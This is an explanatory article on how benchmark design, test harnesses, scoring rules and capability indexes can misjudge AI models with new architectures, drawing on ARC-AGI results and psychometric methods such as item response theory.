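# Why benchmark scores can mislead when a new AI model architecture appears

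## What a benchmark score measures and what a new architecture changes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run several AI models on the same tasks and report, in the simplest case, the percentage each model gets right. Software called a harness presents the tasks, controls what the model keeps from one step to the next, and records the answers. A leaderboard is a public ranking of the results, sometimes with a second quantity beside the score. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, for instance, plots each system's score against its cost per task.

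People mostly read a benchmark score as a sign of general capability, meaning how well a model does across many kinds of task, including kinds it wasn't prepared for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a well-known series of benchmarks, defines general intelligence in nearly the same way in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), as the ability to deal with problems that a system's makers didn't design or train it for. Any single benchmark covers only a small part of that range, so analysts often combine many of them into a capability index. Inferring general capability from scores still requires assumptions about the model being tested, however many benchmarks are used.

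Some of those assumptions concern the model's architecture, meaning the structure of its computation, not its data or training. One architecture, the transformer, has dominated language modelling since soon after researchers at Google published it in 2017. According to the foundation, benchmark scores then kept rising for years through more data and computing power alone, with no further change of architecture.

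That uniformity hid many measurement errors, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the gaps between their scores. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an awkward answer format lowers every transformer's score by 5 points. Two transformers that should score 70 and 65 then score 65 and 60, so the gap between them is still right. Now add a model with a new architecture that should also score 70 but loses 12 points to the same format. It scores 58 and ranks below a model it should beat. These errors never cancelled exactly, even among transformers, but they cancel best within a model family, a group of models that share an architecture or a line of descent. They cancel least reliably in comparisons between a new architecture and the established family around which people built the tests.

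### The designs

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer each token can draw on every earlier token through an operation called attention. For the token at position $t$ the model computes three lists of numbers: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the query with the key of every token so far, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

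$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. A text of $n$ tokens needs about $n^2/2$ comparisons, so 1,000 tokens take half a million and 100,000 tokens take 5 billion. These comparisons let the model look up any detail of the earlier text, since it keeps a key and a value for every token. A standard transformer writes one token at a time and feeds each one back in before computing the next.

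Sparse attention keeps this mechanism but lets each token use only some of the earlier ones. With 2,000 earlier tokens selected per step, the 100,000-token text needs at most 200 million comparisons, 25 times fewer than with full attention, not counting the computation needed to select the tokens. The method fails when the selection leaves out a token that matters.

Linear attention removes the exponential from the formula. The sum then regroups into a running total, which the model updates once per token:

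$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The matrix $S_t$ is a fixed-size state, so it takes up the same memory after a million tokens as after ten, and the computation needed to read a text grows only in proportion to its length. Recalling every stored value exactly requires keys at right angles to one another, and a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such keys. Past that point, the entries start to interfere with one another. Practical versions fade or overwrite old entries, which limits the interference but doesn't eliminate it.

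State space models, which come from control engineering, work in a similar way. They update a state $h_t$ by a rule of the form $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, where $x_t$ is the current input, and compute the output as $y_t = C h_t$. In Mamba, the best-known version for language, $B$, $C$ and the rate at which the state fades depend on the current token, so the model can retain some inputs and let others fade. Hybrids combine many layers that have a fixed-size state with a few ordinary attention layers, and are meant to keep exact lookup while using a fraction of the computation and memory.

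Diffusion language models start from a block of blanks or noise and refine many tokens at once over several passes, much as image generators do with pixels. Ordinary language models write one token at a time. The ARChitects, a team in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, spent the first half of the contest improving an ordinary model, then submitted a masked diffusion model and finished second.

Small looping models apply the same few layers repeatedly to an internal state before they produce an answer. This lets them do a long computation with very few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their intermediate steps are lists of numbers, whereas a large language model would write out its reasoning in words. An early example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, has only about 7 million parameters, and A. Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on it won ARC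 Prize's top paper award in 2025.

In late 2026 the transformer is still the dominant architecture, though the term covers more variety than it used to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about the structure of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot tell how much sparse or linear attention they use. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclose more. In the second half of 2025, DeepSeek released a model with sparse attention, Alibaba's Qwen team released one that mixes linear and ordinary attention, and NVIDIA and IBM released hybrids with state space layers. All of these models still use some form of attention. Pure state space models and diffusion language models seem to be much rarer in everyday use, and the small looping models are mostly research systems for puzzles.

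### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

Many arguments about new designs involve the ARC Prize Foundation's three ARC-AGI benchmarks. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. In each task, a solver gets a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new input. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a toy example in which every input is a two-by-two grid with one coloured cell, and the output has that colour in all four cells. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, with a different rule each time. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

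The ARC Prize foundation publishes some tasks and hides others so that developers cannot train on the hidden ones. Its *ARC-AGI-2* page lists 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. One set is public, and another is semi-private because the foundation uses it to test commercial models over the internet, which may leak some tasks to the models' makers. The foundation scores the competition on the third set, which is private and has not been shared with outsiders. After trials with more than 400 people, the foundation expects a system's scores on the three sets to agree within a percentage point, unless the system has overfitted to the public tasks.

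ARC-AGI-2 now has little room left to separate one strong design from another. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% on the private set in the results of December 4, 2026, compared with 24.03% for the winner a year earlier. Four teams passed the organisers' 85% target. The foundation plans a new benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the controls and the goal. For each level, the harness divides a typical human's number of moves by the model's and squares the result, so a model that needs ten times as many moves earns 1%. Most of the material is now hidden rather than public, with 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and the foundation deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public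 ones. The best commercial model scored 0.50% at launch. Faisal reports that by December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% under the standard harness.

### From architecture to score

At least six things affect where a model with a given design ranks on such a leaderboard: its ability at that kind of task, its exposure to similar material during training, how well it fits the answer format, the memory the test harness allows, the computing budget, and chance. Each can raise or lower a new model's score relative to an established model's.

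Even the part of a score that reflects real ability can mislead. Faisal lists a 2026 result in which a model of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That beats the winning score of 2025, and it may contain no artefact. But it reflects ability at grid puzzles, and a model that small very likely can do little else. A benchmark can also miss a new architecture's strengths. If a fixed-size state makes a model good at following very long streams of text, a benchmark made of small grids won't measure that.

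Exposure to test material is harder to detect from outside. The foundation describes a simple way to prepare a model for ARC-AGI without using the hidden tasks. Developers have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat the process for up to millions of puzzles. The foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, by accident or design. Its evidence includes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the standard ARC colours, and the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC material, but no evidence that it included the hidden tasks. An established model family trained on such material for years has an advantage over a newcomer with a fresh training set.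 The newcomer has the advantage if its developers trained it specifically for the test.

ARC-AGI-1 and 2 give credit for an answer only when every cell is right. A model that gets 99% of cells right, with errors scattered at random, would produce a perfect 100-cell grid $0.99^{100}$ of the time, or 37%, and a perfect full grid of 900 cells about once in 8,500 attempts. Another model with the same accuracy per cell would score about 99% if all its errors fell on a few tasks that it failed completely. The softer measure mentioned in the guide, the share of correct cells, would score the two models equally. So if a new design changes how errors cluster, the scoring rule alone can determine whether it appears to perform very well or very badly.

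The harness matters as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. The result is part of a dispute that began with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned an earlier model. People can also raise a score without improving the model by building strategy into the harness. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

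Computing budgets are hard to equalise. Under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at "max", but 35.2% with reasoning switched off, so more reasoning did not consistently help. The run without reasoning also cost more, at almost 50,000 dollars compared with about 26,000 for the "max" run, presumably because a model that understands a game early needs fewer turns. An "equal budget" could mean equal tokens, dollars, moves or hours, and each choice favours some models over others. A cap on tokens favours a looping model, because its extra computation never appears as text. A cap on hours disadvantages any new architecture that runs on immature software, because engineers have spent years making transformers fast.

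A benchmark score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the test. If a test has 120 tasks and a model's true success rate is 50%, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/120}$, or about 4.6 percentage points, so any result from 41% to 59% would be unremarkable. Comparing two models task by task on the same test usually narrows the uncertainty about the gap between them, but a lead of three or four points on a test this small still means little.

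A score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Many results are reported as pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. If a model has a 60% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all four attempts fail with probability $0.4^4$, so its pass@4 is $1 - 0.4^4$, or about 97%. ARC-AGI-2 allows two attempts, which would give the same model 84%.

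However, independence is a strong assumption. A model that always solves six problems in ten and never solves the other four scores 60% on a single try, and its pass@4 is also 60%. A single-try score of 60% is compatible with any pass@4 from 60% to 97%, depending on how success varies from problem to problem. Designs can differ a lot in how much they gain from extra tries. A looping model with no randomness gains nothing because it gives the same answer every time, while a model with varied output gains a good deal. Even when pass@k is high, the user still has to recognise the right answer among the k produced.

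### Errors in both directions

When a benchmark score overstates how good a new architecture is, investors fund it, customers build on it, and laboratories move researchers and computing time to it from work that may have been going better. These mistakes are expensive, but people tend to discover them, because those who paid for the model use it and are disappointed.

A score that is too low has no such correction. The large AI developers have safety frameworks that require them to add safeguards before release if tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give serious help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Suppose a new architecture works poorly with the test harness, and the model scores a third of what it would with a better setup on a test of hacking skill. That is roughly the gap OpenAI reported for its own model on ARC-AGI-3. The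 model could then score well below the threshold, and the developer could release it without the safeguards. Attackers who found the better setup might be the first to discover the error.

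## How many scores become one measure of general capability

One reason to combine many benchmarks into a single capability index is that errors that differ from test to test should average out. If one benchmark's answer format lowers a new model's score, the other benchmarks may make up for it. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the tests share, and someone still has to choose how much weight each test gets. In the indexes described here, the weights come from statistics on the scores of existing models, nearly all of them transformers.

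Whether the resulting number measures general capability is a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this as how far a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Most defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

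Construct validity requires, in part, that a test's scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and only with those. AI benchmarks have trouble meeting the second condition because their scores correlate with scores on nearly every other benchmark. A capability index depends on this broad correlation.

### Why scores rise together

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. The weakest, between pronoun puzzles and competition mathematics problems, was 0.42. Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's test results in 1904 and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it.

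Principal component analysis turns such a pattern into one number. The analyst first rescales each benchmark so that its scores have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The next step is to find weights $v_j$, with squares that add up to one, that make the weighted sum

$$G(m) = \sum_j v_j\, z_{mj}$$

vary as much as possible from model to model. Here $z_{mj}$ is model $m$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$, and $G$ is the first principal component. If all $K$ benchmarks correlate equally at $r$, this component accounts for a share $(1 + (K-1)r)/K$ of the total variance. Five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%, and five that correlate at 0.875 would give 90%. Krakauer's result for five benchmarks and 19 models was also 90%, compared with 40 to 60% for typical batteries of human tests. With a related method, factor analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM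 Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models.

The first component captured a smaller share, about half the variance, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The analysis included only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The share was probably smaller because the tests were more varied and the sample had fewer very weak old models, which score badly on every test and so raise all the correlations. The weights were still all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks that carried most of the weight, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

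A second component, the largest pattern left after general capability, was only just larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office work (0.42 for The Agent Company, 0.35 for OSWorld) and negative weights to video understanding (−0.35), visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). A colleague of the analyst recognised this profile as Claude's, so the component was nicknamed "Claudiness". It reflected a difference between model families, with the five highest scores all going to versions of Claude and the five lowest to OpenAI models.

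The first component could dominate for several reasons, which have different implications for a new architecture. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, with a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate but developers work on them all at once because customers want them. Both worlds would produce much the same table of scores. Strong results on a few benchmarks are good evidence about the rest in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world they are evidence that developers worked on the abilities those few benchmarks test. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

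Krakauer adds that models are not independent draws from a population, whereas people in a psychological study roughly are. Each new model is meant to improve on earlier ones, most train on overlapping text from the internet, and laboratories optimise for well-known benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size, because bigger models do better at almost everything.

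These reasons may not apply to a new architecture. People who are good at mental arithmetic tend to be good at reasoning in general, but a pocket calculator's arithmetic is not evidence that it can reason. A small looping model that does well on grid puzzles may be a similar case, because its score did not come from the size and broad training that linked skill at grid puzzles to other skills in transformers.

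### The model behind Epoch's index

Epoch AI's index doesn't use principal components. Its basis is a statistical model that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, with Google DeepMind's funding. Every model $m$ gets one number for its capability, $C_m$. Every benchmark $b$ gets two: a difficulty $D_b$, and a slope $\alpha_b$ that determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

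$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores level off near 100% for models far above that capability and near zero for models far below it.

A computer starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore set one benchmark, WinoGrande, to difficulty 0 and slope 1 and measured everything else relative to it.

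Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 73% on X and 27% on Y. By the formula, A's capability is one unit above X's difficulty and one unit below Y's, so Y is two units harder than X. Model B, tested only on Y, scores 50%. Its capability therefore equals Y's difficulty, which puts B one unit above A and predicts a score of 88% on X. That prediction assumes that the gap in difficulty between X and Y is the same for B as for A. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing and many comparisons depended on links of this kind.

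The current index keeps the formula but estimates a range of plausible values for each number. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. It gives WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If a badly fitting test format took 10 percentage points off each score, the difference in slopes means the model would look about 5 index points weaker judged by WeirdML alone, and about 2 points weaker judged by ARC-AGI alone.

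Ho and colleagues list several limits of their method. One number cannot fully describe capability, because different companies' models have different specialised strengths. Benchmarks often lack realism, lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and contain wrong answers, and their scores depend on the test setup. The fit uses each benchmark's average and ignores individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have yet done well on them. It is also unclear what a capability of 3, for example, means in practice. When used to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress, the method falsely detected one in 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration.

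A further problem is that a new model's scores hardly change the estimated difficulties and slopes, which the scores of many older models have largely settled. Its capability is in effect the value of $C_m$ that best fits its scores, given how hard the benchmarks were for other models. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* deliberately holds the difficulties and slopes fixed and refits each model's capability on mathematics or software benchmarks alone, so a model can have 160 points for mathematics and 155 overall. For a new architecture, a large gap between such figures would be an early warning that the overall score hides uneven ability.

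The index gives a model a value only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, which would exclude most systems built for a single kind of puzzle. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low values even if they are very capable in their domain, and that developers who optimise for benchmarks can push values too high.

### When equal ability does not give equal scores

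The condition that would make these comparisons fair is measurement invariance. Models of equal ability must have equal chances on each question, whatever their family. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against judging AI by human tests, gives the formal definition, which comes from Meredith (1993):

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

$X$ is the observed score, $\xi$ the true ability, $g$ the test-taker's group, and $F$ the probability distribution of the score. Test-takers with the same ability should have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. If they don't, a gap between two groups' scores mixes a difference in ability with a difference in how the test works for each group.

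A weaker condition, called metric invariance, still allows some comparisons. Under it, the score follows $X = \tau_g + \lambda \xi + \text{noise}$, where $\lambda$ is the same for all families but the constant $\tau_g$ differs between them. The constant cancels in a comparison between two models from the same family, but a comparison between a newcomer and an incumbent (a model from an established family) is off by the difference between their families' constants.

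A single scale of capability fails when the test-takers include people, who are an extreme example of a different architecture. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reports that most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and near chance on questions like those in GPQA, while many AI models do the reverse. No single ordering of the two benchmarks by difficulty fits both groups. A statistical model with four separate abilities predicted left-out scores much better than one with a single ability. The four abilities are hard to estimate, though, because only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score. The statistical model needed extra assumptions to settle on one set of abilities, and even then four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

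Psychometricians, who study the design of tests, look for such failures one question at a time. A question shows "differential item functioning" if it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) describes a standard check called Lord's chi-square test. The researcher estimates each question's difficulty separately for the two groups, puts both sets of estimates on a common scale, and tests whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would produce. In that study, no question worked differently for men and women.

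The simplest item response model, the Rasch model, shows what an undetected difference does to a score. It has the same form as Epoch AI's formula, but for single questions and with every slope equal to 1:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. An incumbent with $\theta = 1$ answers questions of difficulty $b = 0$ correctly 73% of the time. A newcomer also has $\theta = 1$, but something unrelated to the skill being tested, perhaps the answer format, makes the same questions harder for it, so $b = 1$ and it answers only 50% correctly. An analyst who uses $b = 0$ for both models will estimate the newcomer's ability as $\theta = 0$, one unit below the incumbent's, even though the two models are equally able.

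If every question is one unit harder for the newcomer, Lord's test does not detect the difference. Putting the two sets of difficulties on a common scale removes any constant difference between them, so the newcomer's ability estimate comes out one unit too low. If only half the questions are harder, the newcomer scores 62% and gets an ability estimate of about 0.47. The test can now detect a difference between the halves, but it can't show whether one half is unfairly hard for the newcomer or the other half is unfairly easy. Deciding between these explanations requires other evidence that certain questions are fair to both families, which is usually missing for a new architecture.

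A shift of one unit is realistic. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined school mathematics problems translated from English into other languages. Depending on the language, between 34% and 63% of the tested questions changed significantly in difficulty relative to English, and the mean shift ranged from 0.84 to 1.50 units. The study compared languages rather than architectures, so its results don't indicate which way difficulties would shift for a model with a new architecture. They do show that a question's difficulty can easily change even when the skill it tests stays the same.

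Lord's test also needs many test-takers in each group, and a new architecture may have only one or two. One model's right or wrong answer to a question gives almost no basis for estimating how hard that question is for its whole family. Repeated attempts help measure that model's strengths, but they can't separate its peculiarities from those of the architecture. Large samples of AI models cause problems too. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve.

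### Tests on existing model families

The most direct test of invariance across model families is that of Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* They took individual answers from thousands of open models in five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) and fitted

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\eta_{im} + b_i + \delta_{i,f}\big)$$

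The term $\eta_{im}$ stands for model $m$'s abilities as they bear on question $i$, $b_i$ is the question's easiness, and $\delta_{i,f}$ is any remaining advantage that family $f$ has on that question. Zheng and Yang then kept the half of each benchmark's questions on which the families differed least, weighted them to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty, and ranked the models again. To avoid circularity, they chose the questions using models from one set of uploaders and ranked models from another.

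Overall the rankings held up well. Only 2.5 to 4.2% of comparisons between models from different families changed direction. Among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, reversals were far more common, and on four of the five benchmarks they were well above the rate for equally short random selections of questions:

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed, questions with small family differences | Reversed, random questions |
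|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a lead of under one point between models from different families was almost uninformative, because such pairs reversed nearly as often as they would by coin toss. Part of this effect was unrelated to family, since near-tied models within one family also changed places more often than under random selection. The additional effect between families was 6.7 to 18.0 percentage points on the four benchmarks. No family gained consistently across benchmarks, and a blinded check of the questions' content found no topic that explained the differences.

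These results are fairly reassuring about large gaps between established families, but they are much weaker evidence about a new architecture. All five families are essentially transformers, and Zheng and Yang note that their family labels mix architecture with training, data and the habits of whoever uploaded the model. Their method also estimates ability from the same answers, so a handicap that affected one family on every question would appear as lower ability.

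On a smaller scale, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench, a safety benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Models with the same estimated overall tendency to refuse should pass each item equally often, but on several items the two companies' models didn't. Which items failed this check depended on how the researchers had estimated the overall tendency.

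Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied the structure of benchmark scores from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. Of the six structures they compared, one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fitted well and predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone. Information about who had contributed a model explained about 9% of the variation in rankings, and architecture explained less. This is weak evidence that architecture matters little, because the leaderboard's architecture categories mostly separate one transformer from another. Hardy and colleagues also warn that many entries are modified copies of a few base models. The sample may therefore contain only a handful of independent designs, and the copies make the estimates look more precise than they are and pull the structure towards the dominant families.

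### The case for a single scale

One argument for a single scale is that a dominant common dimension was still there in 2025, even though the models in the data had changed a great deal since 2019. Over that period, developers added training on human feedback, split models into specialised parts of which only some are active at a time, and taught models to reason at length before answering. Ho and colleagues tested the most abrupt change, the arrival of reasoning models, by extending the trend in the best models' capability from September 2024, just before the first of them appeared. The forecast for the following year was only slightly too low. However, this mostly shows that progress stayed fairly steady, which can happen even if the correlations between benchmarks change.

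Krakauer examined the correlations directly and found signs that they changed when reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. A sceptic would expect this drop, but the later figure comes from only four models. With so few, the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated, and one unusual model could change the figure a lot.

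Predictions are better evidence because they can fail. Ho and colleagues compared their capability numbers with time horizons published by the organisation METR. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people need for the task. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The capability numbers explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, whereas the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Within the index itself, predicted scores explained on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Kearns's results suggest that the predictions can improve further, because a statistical model that separated size from capability predicted held-out benchmarks more accurately than one that built its capability estimates from principal components.

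The same check works for a single new model. An evaluator can leave out one benchmark, estimate the model's capability from the others, and compare its predicted score on the missing benchmark with its actual score. If the other benchmarks place the model at 150 on Epoch AI's scale, it should score about 72% on ARC-AGI. A score of 25% would be typical of a model at 140, and if that miss is much larger than the usual error on ARC-AGI, one number doesn't describe the model. Epoch AI suggests a more demanding version that uses an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual skill, but outsiders don't know which skills are unusual for a model because they can't see what it trained on.

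Passing such a check would be evidence that the new model's strengths follow the familiar pattern, but not that their measured level is right. Suppose a model should score 150 on the index, but a mismatch with the usual test setup lowers its results on every benchmark by the equivalent of 5 index points. It would then score 48% on ARC-AGI and 49% on WeirdML, exactly what the index predicts for a model at 145. Every held-out prediction would succeed, and the error would be found only when someone retested the model with a different setup.

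## How question format and scoring rules can favour the older design

The simplest way to score a language model is to give it ordinary text instead of questions and record how much probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Researchers often start with this method when they compare a new architecture with a transformer, because it takes little compute and works on models too small to answer questions well.

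### Perplexity and bits per byte

If a model gave the correct next token a probability $p$, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, in units called nats. Certainty costs nothing and a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over the $T$ tokens of a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 11 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

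The average is per token, and models differ in their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A tokenizer with longer tokens leaves the model fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder. To compare across tokenizers, the evaluator adds up the loss over the whole text, converts it from nats to bits by dividing by $\ln 2$, and divides by the number of bytes $N$, which is the same for every model:

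$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{N \ln 2} = \frac{T}{N}\,\log_2 \text{PPL}$$

Take two models and 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Perplexity | Total loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 2.4 nats | 11.0 | 600 nats | 0.87 |
| Model B | 200 | 2.9 nats | 18.2 | 580 nats | 0.84 |

B is the better model despite its much worse score, because it assigned the whole text a probability $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as high as A did. The distortion is largest for designs that drop the tokenizer and read single bytes. A byte-level model exactly as good as B would have a perplexity of 1.8.

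Bits per byte is a fair comparison only if both models have the same preceding text as context. A window of 2,048 tokens holds about 8,200 bytes for model A and about 10,200 for model B, so the window needs to be set in bytes too.

### Two ways to score multiple choice

In likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. The harness computes the probability the model gives to each option $o$ as a continuation of the question $x$, and the highest total wins:

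$$S(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p(o_i \mid x, o_{<i})$$

The scored option can be the full text of the answer or, when the prompt lists the choices as A to D, a single letter. Full-text scoring penalises long answers because every extra token adds some loss, so many harnesses divide by length, which can change the model's answer. If a two-token option has a total log-probability of −4 nats and a six-token option has −6, the first scores higher on the total but the second scores higher per token (−1 against −2). Dividing by tokens also makes the result depend on the tokenizer, while dividing by bytes avoids this.

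The alternative is to let the model write an answer and have a program find the chosen letter in the text. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) compared the two approaches by testing Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote answers with no worked examples in the prompt, 75.2% when it wrote them after five examples, and 75.8% under conventional likelihood scoring with five examples. A fourth setup, which put the question in the model's chat format and read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply, gave a score of 21.1%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The letter did not reliably come first in that format, so the scoring program was reading probabilities from the wrong place.

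The same mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6. All three models are transformers, so architecture didn't cause these differences, and Verma did not isolate what did. But a scoring method checked on one model family can clearly fail on another, and when a new architecture appears, the method hasn't yet been checked on it. If an unfamiliar model scores 21% on MMLU, most readers will conclude that it learned very little, even though the scoring method may have caused the low score.

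Smaller choices also affect scores. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% when only the order of the five worked examples changed. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, describes an experiment by Fatemi and colleagues on questions about graphs (networks of points and links). Changing only the text description of a graph moved accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 points, depending on the task.

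### Why diffusion language models fit likelihood scoring badly

A model that writes left to right can compute the likelihood of an answer option in one pass, by multiplying next-token probabilities. A masked diffusion model can't use this method because it learns to fill in blanks when a random share of the tokens is hidden, and it would need a lot of computation to find the exact probability of a whole passage.

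What it can provide is a bound. Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters trained from scratch. To score an option of $m$ tokens, they hide $l$ of them, with $l$ drawn evenly from 1 to $m$, and measure how well the model restores the hidden ones:

$$-\ln p(o \mid x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{m}{l} \sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\ln p(o_i \mid x,\ \text{visible tokens})\Big]$$

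A ten-token answer option has 1,023 possible patterns of hidden tokens and a twenty-token option has over a million, so the harness averages over randomly sampled patterns. LLaDA's developers used 128 samples per option.

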